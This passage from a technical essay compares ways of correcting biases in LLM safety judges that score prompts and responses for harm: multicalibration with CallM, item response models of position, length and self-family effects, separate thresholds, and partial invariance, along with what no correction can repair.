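The permitted calibration error is small by design, but dividing by the share makes the guarantee weak for rare groups.

The researchers tested CallM with one main judge, Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B, on five datasets of 709 to 73,900 comparisons. Without being told the groups, CallM reduced the judge's calibration error by a median of 64% for the order of the answers, 60% for their length and 46% for whether they came from the judge's own model family. The best reductions from other methods were 36%, 22% and 31%. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average. When CallM was told the groups, the remaining length error fell by about a third. The gains were generally largest on the big datasets. On the smallest, the order error was still 12.5% when CallM was told the groups.

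One of the datasets consists of safety-related prompts, but the researchers counted the more helpful answer as correct, not the safer one, so none of the results concern harm. The results also can't show whether judges treat prompts and responses differently, because every comparison is between two responses.

Using CallM for text role would require a judge that gives the probability that a single text is harmful, and human harm labels for both prompts and responses. The researchers leave single-text scoring to future work. Role would be one of the named groups, probably combined with harm category, since GPT-5's errors differ so much between violence and sexual content. Microsoft's data would be too small for this, because its 146 harmful response decisions, if spread evenly over four categories and five confidence bands, would leave about seven in each combination.

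Another, less obvious problem is that a multicalibrated judge doesn't have measurement invariance. In the invented example with 1,000 prompts and 1,000 responses, the judge treated both roles alike, but 94% of its flags on prompts were right, compared with only 40% of its flags on responses. Multicalibration by role would turn a flag into a score of 0.94 for a prompt and 0.40 for a response. Truly harmful prompts would then average 0.79 and truly harmful responses 0.32, so the correction would create differential item functioning (DIF) in a judge that had none. A filter that blocked everything above 0.5 would let every response through.

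Both properties are useful, but one score can't have both when the judge is imperfect and the base rates differ. An operator deciding whether to send a text to a human reviewer needs to know how likely it is to be harmful, which a multicalibrated score provides. A researcher comparing the harm in a prompt with the harm in its response needs equally harmful texts to get equal scores.

### Modelling the judge's biases

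Item response models take a different approach, estimating a judge's biases together with the quality being measured. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, combine scores and pairwise preferences in one model. For preferences, the log odds that a judge picks answer A over answer B are

quality of A − quality of B + position effect + judge's affinity for A − judge's affinity for B

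They also add a term for length, and for scores they use a many-facet Rasch model with a severity for each judge.

Fitting the model to GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with chatbots, gave an estimated preference of 0.41 logits for models from GPT-4's own family, enough to turn an even contest into a 60% win rate. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gained 0.16 logits, enough for a win rate of about 54%. The corrected and uncorrected rankings differed on the order of roughly one pair of models in ten.

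The length effect is fairly well supported, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.27. The affinity estimate has no interval. GPT-4 is also the judge, so favouritism towards its own family would look much the same as a real advantage of that family. The direction of the correction is puzzling too, because removing favouritism should lower the favoured models' scores, but the paper reports that these models received the largest upward corrections.

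A term for whether the text is a prompt or a response would have the same problem without an independent measure of harm. Katoch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet checked at scale whether scores corrected this way measure what they are supposed to.

### Separate thresholds for prompts and responses

The easiest fix for a company that only runs a filter is to set separate cutoffs for prompts and responses. The judges in Microsoft's study first graded each text from 0 to 7, so an operator could, for example, block prompts at level 2 or above and responses at level 1 or above. Choosing the cutoffs requires human labels for both prompts and responses, but no statistical model.

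Lowering the threshold for responses suits DeepSeek better than GPT-5, because DeepSeek's threshold is higher for responses than for prompts. Under the signal-detection model, lowering it until DeepSeek flagged 5.3% of safe responses, the same share as for safe prompts, would raise its recall on responses from 0.32 to about 0.54. In Microsoft's data, DeepSeek would catch about 31 more harmful responses but wrongly flag about 185 more safe ones. Its recall on prompts is 0.86, so most of the gap in recall between prompts and responses would remain.

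If the judge separates harmful from safe texts less well among responses than among prompts, no cutoff for responses can match both the recall and the false-positive rate it has on prompts, so the operator also has to choose which one to equalize. A company worried about dangerous instructions might choose equal recall, while one whose users complain about blocked answers might choose equal false-positive rates.

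### Linking the scales through shared questions

If the judge answers several questions about each text, a researcher can correct the scores more precisely by using partial invariance. The researcher finds the questions whose intercepts and loadings are similar for prompts and responses, uses them to put both on one scale, and lets the intercepts or loadings of the other questions differ.

In an invented example, a judge answers five questions about each text. Four work equally well for prompts and responses, but on the fifth the judge scores every response one point too low. The five-question average therefore understates the harm in responses by 0.2 points. Once the model has estimated the fifth question's lower intercept for responses, it can add the missing point back. This keeps more information than deleting the question, which still helps rank responses against each other.

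Unlike a separate threshold, this method shows where the bias is. If a judge treats responses differently only when asked about intent, a developer could reword that one question. The method also needs fewer human labels, because the four sound questions link prompt scores to response scores. But, as with anchor items, someone has to establish that those questions are sound, because any bias they share will affect every comparison.

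Nobody seems to have identified questions that link prompts and responses in this way. The ten questions on the hate speech scale are candidates, at least for hateful content, but researchers would first have to try them on chatbot responses.

### What no correction can repair

The estimated rate of harm can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong. With the right error rates, the formula recovers the exact count of 146 harmful response decisions from GPT-5's flags, but 76 of those remain unflagged and 233 of the 303 flags remain false alarms. The corrected count is enough for a researcher who wants to know how often a chatbot produces harm, but it doesn't help a user whose harmless answer the filter blocks or who receives a harmful answer that the judge missed. New thresholds and multicalibration do change verdicts, but they can correct them only to the extent that the judge's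 scores, or the text summary that CallM adds, contain the information needed to tell harmful texts from harmless ones.

All of these methods also inherit the human standard used to calibrate them. Suppose annotators label 3% of a chatbot's responses harmful but would have labelled only 2% harmful if they had read the same texts as user prompts. A perfect correction would give 3%, and multicalibration by role would train a judge that had treated both roles alike to reproduce the annotators' difference. Partial invariance depends less on human grades, but someone must still judge that the linking questions mean the same thing in a prompt as in a response.
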